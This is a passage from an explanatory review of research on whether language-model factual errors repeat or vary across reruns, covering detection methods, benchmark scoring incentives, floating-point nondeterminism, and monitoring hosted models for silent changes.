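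The paper also sorts questions by whether the model's self-consistency reaches 0.8. Answers that reach this threshold are classed as stable right answers or stable errors, and the rest as random. On TruthfulQA most errors were stable. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the American civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. On Med-HALT far more of the errors varied, often between numbers. The same model gave answers of one, one and a half, and two when asked how many hours without progress define a certain complication of labour. Wiki-FACTOR fell between the two. Accuracy on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT was typically 25% to 30%, but the models gave a consistently right answer to only 15% to 20% of the questions.

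The benchmarks may differ partly because of the method. Shuffling the worked examples doesn't change the question, but shuffling the options moves the answer, and the GPQA experiment shows how much that can matter. Some Med-HALT questions also refer to images that aren't in the dataset, so a model can do little more than guess. The number of versions can't explain the difference, since TruthfulQA had the most versions and the fewest changes.

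Guessing is easiest to see on questions with two possible answers. On a benchmark of true and false statements, the oldest model, GPT-J-6B, changed its answer at least once on every statement and was right 51% of the time. Llama3-8B-Instruct was right 93% of the time and changed its answer on 13% of the statements.

The same paper tests retrieval, a common remedy for factual errors in which software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Retrieval from Wikipedia increased the share of consistently right answers, but it also turned many stable errors into varying ones and a smaller number of varying errors into stable ones. Different paraphrases of a question often retrieved different documents. For example, when asked what year a man named Tarracino retired, the model mostly chose 1992 without retrieval. With retrieval, only some paraphrases brought up a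 document with the correct year, 1989, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

On Wiki-FACTOR, the search returned different documents for 69% to 75% of the questions with varying answers, but for only 24% to 29% of the questions with consistently right answers. On FEVER, a benchmark of claims to verify, the documents differed for most questions in every group, so there is less evidence there that the documents explain the varying answers. For a user, a varying error is a partial improvement on a stable one, because some wordings now produce the right answer and the user can notice that something is wrong by asking again.

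### Detecting errors by disagreement

Several methods for detecting hallucinations automate this idea. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, works as follows:

1. The software puts the same question to the model several times at a temperature above 0.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other, so "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" form one group.
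3. It calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups, using the formula H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups.
4. If H exceeds a chosen threshold, the software flags the answer as a likely error.

Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. H is then about 0.90, and the software would probably raise a warning. If all ten answers are the same, H is 0, whether the answer is Canberra or Sydney. SelfCheckGPT, another method from 2023, applies the same principle to longer texts. It compares a passage with further samples from the same model and flags what the samples don't support, so it doesn't flag a falsehood that all the samples repeat.

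Tan and colleagues measured how much this matters, using four open models from 2024 and two sets of free-form questions. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one; random guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy reached 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The result can fall below 0.5 because a self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, while some right answers come with a little disagreement and so receive higher error scores.

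The researchers had more success with a probe, a small network that they trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. It scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. Adding a second probe, which uses the activity of a different language model as it processes the same answer, raised the scores to 0.81 to 0.93. The second model helps because it often makes different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

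For *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 520 cases in total. In 99 cases the answers disagreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 61 of them. In the other 421 cases all five agreed, and 40 of those answers were wrong. Withholding an answer whenever the five disagree would therefore raise the accuracy of the answers given from about 81% to 90.5%, but leave 19% of the cases unanswered. A stricter threshold couldn't remove the remaining 40 errors, because this rule already requires complete agreement. More samples might expose some of them, since an answer with an 80% probability still appears five times in a row about a third of the time. The study's reported accuracies imply that 59 of the 101 errors were on general-knowledge questions and the others involved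 arithmetic or instructions about format.

The weakness extends to methods that don't sample repeated answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* tests four error scores based on a model's probabilities or internal activity. One, adapted from SelfCheckGPT, is the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. For each of the 16 models, the researchers compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and then of consistent and inconsistent answers. With four scores and three benchmarks, there were 12 tests of each kind. Consistent and inconsistent answers differed significantly (p below 0.05) in 11 of the 12 tests, while right and wrong answers differed significantly in only six. On TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable, none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers. The paper acknowledges that averages can hide how well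 a score sorts individual answers, so the result indicates what the scores respond to but does not rank them as detectors.

Asking a different question is sometimes a better way to detect a false answer than repeating the first one. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether package names were valid. Three of them distinguished real names from invented ones, among those they had generated themselves, with over 75% accuracy. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid. The test did not separate invented names that recur from those that don't, so we don't know whether the method works equally well for stable errors.

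### Should "hallucination" include stable errors?

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that vary. They start from the standard statistical split of a predictor's error into bias (a constant deviation from the truth) and variance. They say a model hallucinates when paraphrases of a question lead to different answers, and they classify a false answer that stays the same as bias or missing knowledge. To measure hallucination, they have a model answer several paraphrases with greedy decoding and calculate the share of replies that match the most common one.

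The proposal is practical because nobody needs to know the right answer to measure disagreement, and because the two kinds of error call for different remedies. But the definition has the strange consequence that a model can hallucinate less by repeating a false answer more often. In an example from the paper, a small Qwen model asked for the largest planet named Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, with an agreement of 0.20. After the researchers compressed it, the model answered "the largest planet is the sun" to six of ten paraphrases, and agreement rose to 0.60. Flouro and Chadwick present the case as a warning that a stable answer is not necessarily correct, and they advise always reporting accuracy as well.

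Their experiments give the definition little support. They tested only one model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 50 arithmetic prompts and 50 factual prompts. Their company also has a patent pending on work in this area. On the factual questions, compression lowered average agreement from 0.44 to 0.23, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that the model had collapsed onto stable wrong answers.

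Other researchers use the word "hallucination" differently. Spracklen and colleagues call an invented package a hallucination whether or not the model repeats it. According to *Rethinking Hallucinations*, most of the literature applies the word to any false or nonsensical output, and some authors use "confabulation" for the arbitrary kind. The paper puts correct answers that change when the prompt is reworded in the same category as varying errors, because a user with a slightly different prompt may get a false answer. Tan and colleagues write "error" instead because they consider "hallucination" ambiguous.

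The broad definition suits someone who asks only once, since that person gets a false statement either way and can't tell whether the error would repeat. The choice of definition also changes the measured hallucination rate considerably. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.3-70B answered MMLU-Redux questions wrongly about 19.5% of the time, but it lacked a consistent answer on only 4% of them. With reruns in place of paraphrases, the narrow definition would put its hallucination rate at no more than 4%. A developer could lower that figure further by making the remaining errors repeat, without correcting any of them.

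## Why do some errors repeat while others vary?

Whether a model repeats a false answer depends on how it spreads its probability over the possible answers. Training can lead the model to put nearly all the probability on one false answer, which almost every rerun will then produce, or to divide it among hundreds of false answers, so that two reruns will seldom agree.

### Guessing at rare facts

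In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports that a popular chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all of them false. The original paper also lists three false titles, but each came from a different chatbot, so they don't show whether one model's answer changes on reruns.

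The paper's explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, which means that about 10% of the statements to which it gives a 10% probability are true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a calibrated model that has never seen someone's birthday has to give every date about the same probability. If it picks one of 365 dates at random, it will be right in about one rerun in 365, and two reruns will give the same date equally rarely. The model is wrong almost every time, but its wrong answer keeps changing. On a true-or-false question, a model that knew equally little would be right half the time, so the error would appear in some reruns and not in others.

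To estimate how many facts a model has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

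error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is about 18%. The theory uses the facts seen once to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, and a model may well memorise a fact from a single mention. For country capitals, which appear many times, s is about zero and the bound is uninformative, but models rarely get them wrong.

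The theory limits how low the error rate can go, but it doesn't determine whether the errors repeat. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. If it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", the last two words are the same, so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both. Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate is at least one half. A model that always writes "his mind" and one that chooses at random between "his mind" and "her mind" both have an average error rate of one half, but the first gets the "She" sentence wrong on every run, while the second's errors vary from run to run.

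Some errors have causes other than rarity. Models often invent references even though publications usually appear in many places, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but in ten trials the model answered two or three. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

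### Why models keep guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to make them more useful and truthful. During this stage, called post-training, a model could learn to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this answer because it scores zero, the same as a wrong guess, while a correct guess scores one. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for admitting ignorance.

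Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. According to OpenAI, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy that relies on reruns. Four models answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, and each model then judged whether its own two answers were consistent. If they were, the model gave its first answer; otherwise it abstained. The paper reports scores with and without a one-point penalty for wrong answers, and the difference between them is the share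 of wrong answers.

| Model | Right: one answer | Right: after the check | Wrong: one answer | Wrong: after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The experiment gives a rough idea of how often errors repeat, though it wasn't designed to measure this. A wrong answer remained only if the model judged its second answer consistent with the first. That happened for about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined to answer about a third of the questions, compared with 1% to 7% for the others, so it may have withheld many of its less certain guesses, leaving mainly errors that it repeats. However, two answers are too few to establish that an error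 is stable, and a model may judge its own consistency too leniently.

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved all four models' scores, with or without a penalty. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, less than they would have earned by never answering, because they guessed too often even when the question stated the penalty.

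### Common misconceptions

Pretraining also teaches a model falsehoods that people often write down. Suppose 90% of the training texts that answer a question give the same false answer. A model that reproduces these proportions will give the false answer on about nine reruns in ten at a temperature of 1, on nearly 99% at 0.5, and every time with greedy decoding. As with model A, a majority vote across reruns doesn't correct the error.

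Kalai and colleagues only briefly discuss errors learned from false statements in the training text, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and offer no theorem about them. They note that post-training removes some common misconceptions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* found mostly stable errors on TruthfulQA, which is consistent with models learning them from the training text. But the study didn't count how often each false answer occurs in that text, so it doesn't establish the cause.

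### Errors on facts the model knows

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for errors that missing knowledge can't explain. They gave about 47,000 trivia questions to three small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and collected six answers to each question, one with greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5. Depending on the model and the question set, 31% to 67% of the questions got six right answers, 29% to 64% got none, and only 3% to 5% got a mix of right and wrong answers. Varying errors were much rarer than in the multiple-choice tests of similar models by Pinhanez and colleagues. One likely reason is that a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time when it has four options, but almost never when the question is open.

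The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers were right. They then asked the same questions in other prompts, for example with an instruction to be accurate or in the voice of a hesitant user. The models got 4% to 14% of the known facts wrong in these prompts. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, so the instruction may not be the only reason for the change.

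To check that the knowledge was there, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it towards true answers. On one question set, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The gap supports their distinction between these two kinds of error, although steering failed to correct most errors of either kind.

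Simhi and colleagues measured the models' certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts passed the threshold for high certainty. Guessing doesn't easily explain these errors, because the models had the right answer available and still put most of the probability on a wrong one. Post-training seems to increase certainty in wrong answers. About 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions.

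Simhi and colleagues then tested whether the same questions were answered wrongly across seven groups of ordinary prompts. For each pair of groups, they divided the number of questions answered wrongly in both by the number answered wrongly in at least one. This overlap was 30% to 50% for all errors on known facts. If two groups have equally many errors, an overlap of 40% means that about 57% of the errors in one also occur in the other.

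High-certainty errors had an average overlap of 13% to 41% on one of the question sets, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. This is no higher than the overlap for all errors, but small random samples from two partly matching lists overlap less than the full lists do. Suppose two lists of 1,000 errors share 570, an overlap of 40%. If we draw 200 errors at random from each, the samples will share only about 23, an overlap of 6%. To account for this, the researchers ran a permutation test with 10,000 random sets of errors of the same size as the high-certainty sets. The random sets overlapped by only 4% to 14% on average, and the difference was significant for every model (p < 0.008).

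High-certainty errors are therefore more likely than other errors to persist when the prompt changes. The test doesn't prove that certainty causes this persistence. If some questions have short, familiar-looking answers that the model gives a high probability under any prompt, selecting errors by certainty would pick out those questions each time.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether future AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Like Flouro and Chadwick, they use the statistical split

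error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter around that average. They call variance divided by total error the *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if all errors are consistent and 1 if all of them come from scatter.

In a simple version, wrong answers again score 1 and right ones 0. On a question with error rate p, the average score is p and the target is 0, so the squared bias is p². Adding the variance within the question, p(1 − p), gives p. Averaged over all questions, the imaginary models from earlier give these results:

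| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In this version, the ratio is tied to the reliability coefficient ρ and the average error rate m:

error-incoherence = (1 − ρ)(1 − m).

The second factor matters when comparing models with different error rates. Suppose model B improves, and its chance of failing each question falls from 30% to 10%. Its variance drops from 0.21 to 0.09, and two runs now agree on 82% of questions instead of 58%. But its error-incoherence rises from 0.70 to 0.90, because the squared bias has fallen proportionally more, from 0.09 to 0.01.

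The ratio also depends on what the evaluator scores. Using squared error, a model that guesses birthdays at random has an error-incoherence of only 0.003 if we record just right or wrong, because it is nearly always wrong. If we compare the dates it chose, the ratio is 0.5. Hägele and colleagues mainly compare probability distributions over the answer options, so their figures reflect whether the wrong answers agree. They found similar patterns with two other versions of the split.

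### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included programming problems, GPQA's science questions and MMLU's general-knowledge questions. On GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt differed from sample to sample, so the measured variance includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as rerunning it.

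When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length for every model. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion open. But Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They split each question's answers by reasoning length, and the longer half was considerably more incoherent than the shorter half, at almost the same accuracy.

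This result can't be due to a falling error rate, since accuracy barely changed. But it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter, because a model may reason at length on a given run after it has already run into difficulty. When the models were given larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that long reasoning is at least partly a symptom of that difficulty.

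The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence, so their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Squared bias fell faster than variance on these questions, as in the example of the improved model B. The same pattern was clearer when the researchers trained small networks to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum. Because variance also fell in these experiments, higher error-incoherence does not mean that larger models give less repeatable answers.

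RobertM makes a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, also on LessWrong. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1 while making hardly any errors, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter on the post, apparently one of the paper's authors, agreed that some of the wording overstated the implications for AI alignment and wanted to revise the paper's accompanying blog post in particular. The abstract in the conference listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", while the current text of the paper uses the narrower "error-incoherence".

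### Are more capable models steadier?

Two 2026 studies measured repeatability directly and got different results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The models attempted each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 simulated customer-service cases five times. Accuracy improved substantially over the two years, but agents still succeeded at a task on some runs and failed at it on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs have more chances to differ.

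The weak trend has two other possible explanations. First, the study uses the same consistency measure as *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the average of (2p − 1)², which counts a model that almost always fails as consistent, so a weak model can score higher than a better one. With five runs, a model with a 5% chance of success on every task would average about 0.85, and one with a 50% chance about 0.20. Second, the researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this and ran at their default settings, so many of the newer models had an additional source of variation.

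Mikaelson and colleagues found a much clearer improvement in their experiment with gambles. They tested 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes per generation, and asked for each choice 50 times at a temperature of 1. The choices showed what sure payment a model treated as equal in value to the gamble. This amount varied less between reruns in almost every new generation, and it varied less in larger models than in smaller ones. Changing the question's format also mattered less, with some exceptions among the smaller GPT-5.4 models.

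Much of this improvement may be due to the task. The gamble offered a 50% chance of 20 tokens, so its expected value was 10. As full-size models became steadier, the payment they treated as equal to the gamble moved towards that value. It was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral on the study's scale. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value, which gives the same result however the question is phrased. Older models also came closer to the expected value when the prompt let them reason first or showed all the payments together.

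In more realistic scenarios, answers stayed stable if the text pointed to one clear rule, such as closing a bridge below a certain threshold, even when following the rule didn't give the highest expected value. Answers varied more when the model had to decide whether to maximise a quantity or be cautious.

A choice between two payments also takes only one step, while an agent working through a longer task can go wrong at any step. If each of 30 steps has an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, the agent fails 26% of the time. Two runs then have the same outcome on 98% of single steps but on only 61% of whole tasks. Hägele and colleagues likewise expect variance to build up over a long series of actions unless the system can correct itself, which is difficult when an action can't be undone.

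Neither study tested factual recall. Better reasoning can steady a model's answer to a question it can work out, such as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but a fact like a stranger's birthday can't be worked out. The closest evidence on how model size affects factual errors comes from the comparisons by Tan and colleagues and by Pinhanez and colleagues, in which larger models made far fewer varying errors but kept many of the stable ones.

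## Why can answers change when the model's name has not?

A hosted model can answer the same question differently at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws. Either the computation varies slightly between runs, or the provider has changed something while keeping the model's name. A user who sees only the answers can't easily tell which happened.

### Rounding and the order of addition

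Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and everything in between rounds to one or the other. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the total stays at 1 because each sum rounds back down.

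A model adds up long lists of such numbers for every token it writes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025, explains how the order of addition comes to vary:

1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. With a large batch, each core of the processor can work out whole sums by itself. With a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the partial results.
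3. The new order of addition changes the rounding, which slightly changes the probabilities of the next token.
4. If two tokens were nearly tied, the other one may now come out on top. Greedy decoding picks it, and the model computes all later tokens from a different text.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a tie. In one answer, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another answer to the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it wrote "have".

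They attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads in the processor. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result each time, and it argues that computing a token normally involves no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. On this account, an identical batch would always produce identical output, but users can't control which other requests are batched with theirs. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues fit either explanation, because they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware.

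Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was not a factual error.

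### How far results vary at temperature 0

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The largest effect was on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, which is less than three answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point, although the model's responses diverged at some point on more than 90% of the problems. Most of these differences must have either left the correctness of the answer unchanged or cancelled out in the overall score.

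The scores of the two models that didn't reason at length varied less on AIME, with standard deviations just under 2 points. A long chain of reasoning contains more near-ties between possible next tokens, and each one can change the text that follows. Atil and colleagues also found that runs agreed less when outputs were longer.

The study tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on eight multiple-choice tasks, with ten runs at temperature 0. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The abstract also reports a gap of up to 70%, but this is the share of questions that a model answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, not a difference between two runs. For example, Mixtral, an open model, answered 75% of the college mathematics questions correctly at least once but only 3% correctly in all ten runs, a gap of 72 points. The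 task closest to factual recall was high-school European history, where Mixtral gave the same answer in all ten runs on 55% of the questions, GPT-4o on 81% and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 95%.

Atil and colleagues used these models through hosted services and could only speculate about why the output varied. But when they ran the smallest, Llama-3-8B, on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, its output was the same every time. This fits the explanation that batching and similar techniques cause the variation.

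### The cost of identical answers

Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip. With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the 500 mathematics problems in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues produced diverging texts, but memory use and computing time roughly doubled. They also propose storing the parameters in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation and kept divergence below 3.4%.

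Another approach keeps the precision the same and fixes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the software splits every sum the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. This version slowed the computation by 34% on average, and its developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducible research. It also works at temperatures above 0, because a user can fix the seed, the number that determines the random draws.

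Making answers identical across runs does not make them more accurate. If a true and a false answer are nearly tied, always adding the numbers in the same order turns an intermittent error into either a consistently correct answer or a consistent error, depending on which answer the rounding puts ahead. An evaluator who reruns the question on such a system also learns nothing from the second run.

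### Real changes behind a fixed name

A provider can also change the system without changing the name. It may install new weights, compress the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits (quantisation), send requests to different servers or update the software that runs the model. It may also edit the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's question. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt for users of Grok, the chatbot on X.

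In the best-known study of drift, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) still cites these figures as evidence that models change after release. The first version of the study had reported a fall from about 98% to about 2%, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in that test were prime. On such a test, a model that cannot recognise primes scores 100% if it always answers "prime" and 0% if it always answers "not prime". The 84% and 51% figures come from a later test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, where either fixed answer would score 50%, close to the June result. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, but the original test could not show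 whether it had lost an ability or switched its default answer.

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure overlapped. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. A wrong server setting corrupted the output of three models for between a few days and just over a week. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the processor, disrupted the selection of the most probable tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the bugs to August 5, a month before the fix. The company denied ever lowering quality on purpose because of demand.

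The second fault, in spring 2026, affected the coding tool Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface developers use to reach the models directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. From March 26, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies. Because each change reached different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problem. In broader tests later, the length limit lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation. The complaints mainly concerned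 coding and forgetfulness, so they don't show whether factual errors became more common.

### Comparing samples over time

Outsiders can look for drift by collecting answers regularly and comparing them. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a system called Stability Monitor for this purpose. It watches endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models, and works as follows:

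1. It sends a fixed set of prompts several times each, 800 short requests in all, and converts every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The result is the endpoint's fingerprint.
2. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint and measures the energy distance between the old and new replies to each prompt. It then adds up the distances.
3. A permutation test estimates how often a total at least this large would arise by chance.
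4. The system combines the results of successive tests. When the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and uses the newest fingerprint as the baseline from then on.

The energy distance for one prompt is

2 × mean distance(X, Y) − mean distance(X, X′) − mean distance(Y, Y′),

where X and X′ are two random replies from the old fingerprint, and Y and Y′ two from the new one. Subtracting the last two terms removes the variation that each set of replies already contains. Suppose an endpoint used to answer "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10%, and now the split is 60% to 40%. If we count the two answers as one unit apart, the mean distance is 0.42 between an old and a new reply, 0.18 between two old replies and 0.48 between two new ones. The energy distance is 0.84 − 0.18 − 0.48 = 0.18. Had the split stayed the same, it would be 0, however often the endpoint switched between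 the two cities.

Small samples rarely give a distance of exactly 0, even when the endpoint hasn't changed, so a permutation test is needed. The test pools the old and new replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance, many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. For example, if a model answers a question wrongly in two of ten runs in May and seven of ten in July, about 7% of random splits produce a gap at least that large, so the evidence of a change is weak. Repeated testing also creates false alarms. If the system raised an alarm at every p-value below 0.05, an unchanged endpoint would trigger one about once every 20 checks, so Stability Monitor uses a method designed for evidence that accumulates over time.

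To validate Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server and made one change at a time. The monitor took only one hourly check to detect a move to a newer version of Qwen, a switch from Qwen to Llama, different serving software or 8-bit compression. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change triggered exactly one alarm, but the paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate over a long period.

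The field results were harder to interpret. In November 2025, several providers offered the same open model, Kimi K2. The endpoint of its developer, Moonshot, showed no change, while nearly every fingerprint from another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm. DeepInfra probably did not replace the model every few hours. If its requests went to different machines at different times, two fingerprints could differ even though the mix of machines stayed the same. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such variation makes it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint's usual instability. In December, an alarm was triggered for a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware because a machine had failed.

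### Prompts where two tokens nearly tie

Chauvin and colleagues use near-ties to detect changes in a model. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the reply. On an ordinary prompt at temperature 0, the first token is the same every time, and a small change in the model won't affect it. On a border input, numerical noise makes the first token vary between runs, and a slight change in the parameters can break the tie so that only one token still appears.

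The mathematics is simplest with two tokens. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and at temperature T the probability of the first token is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

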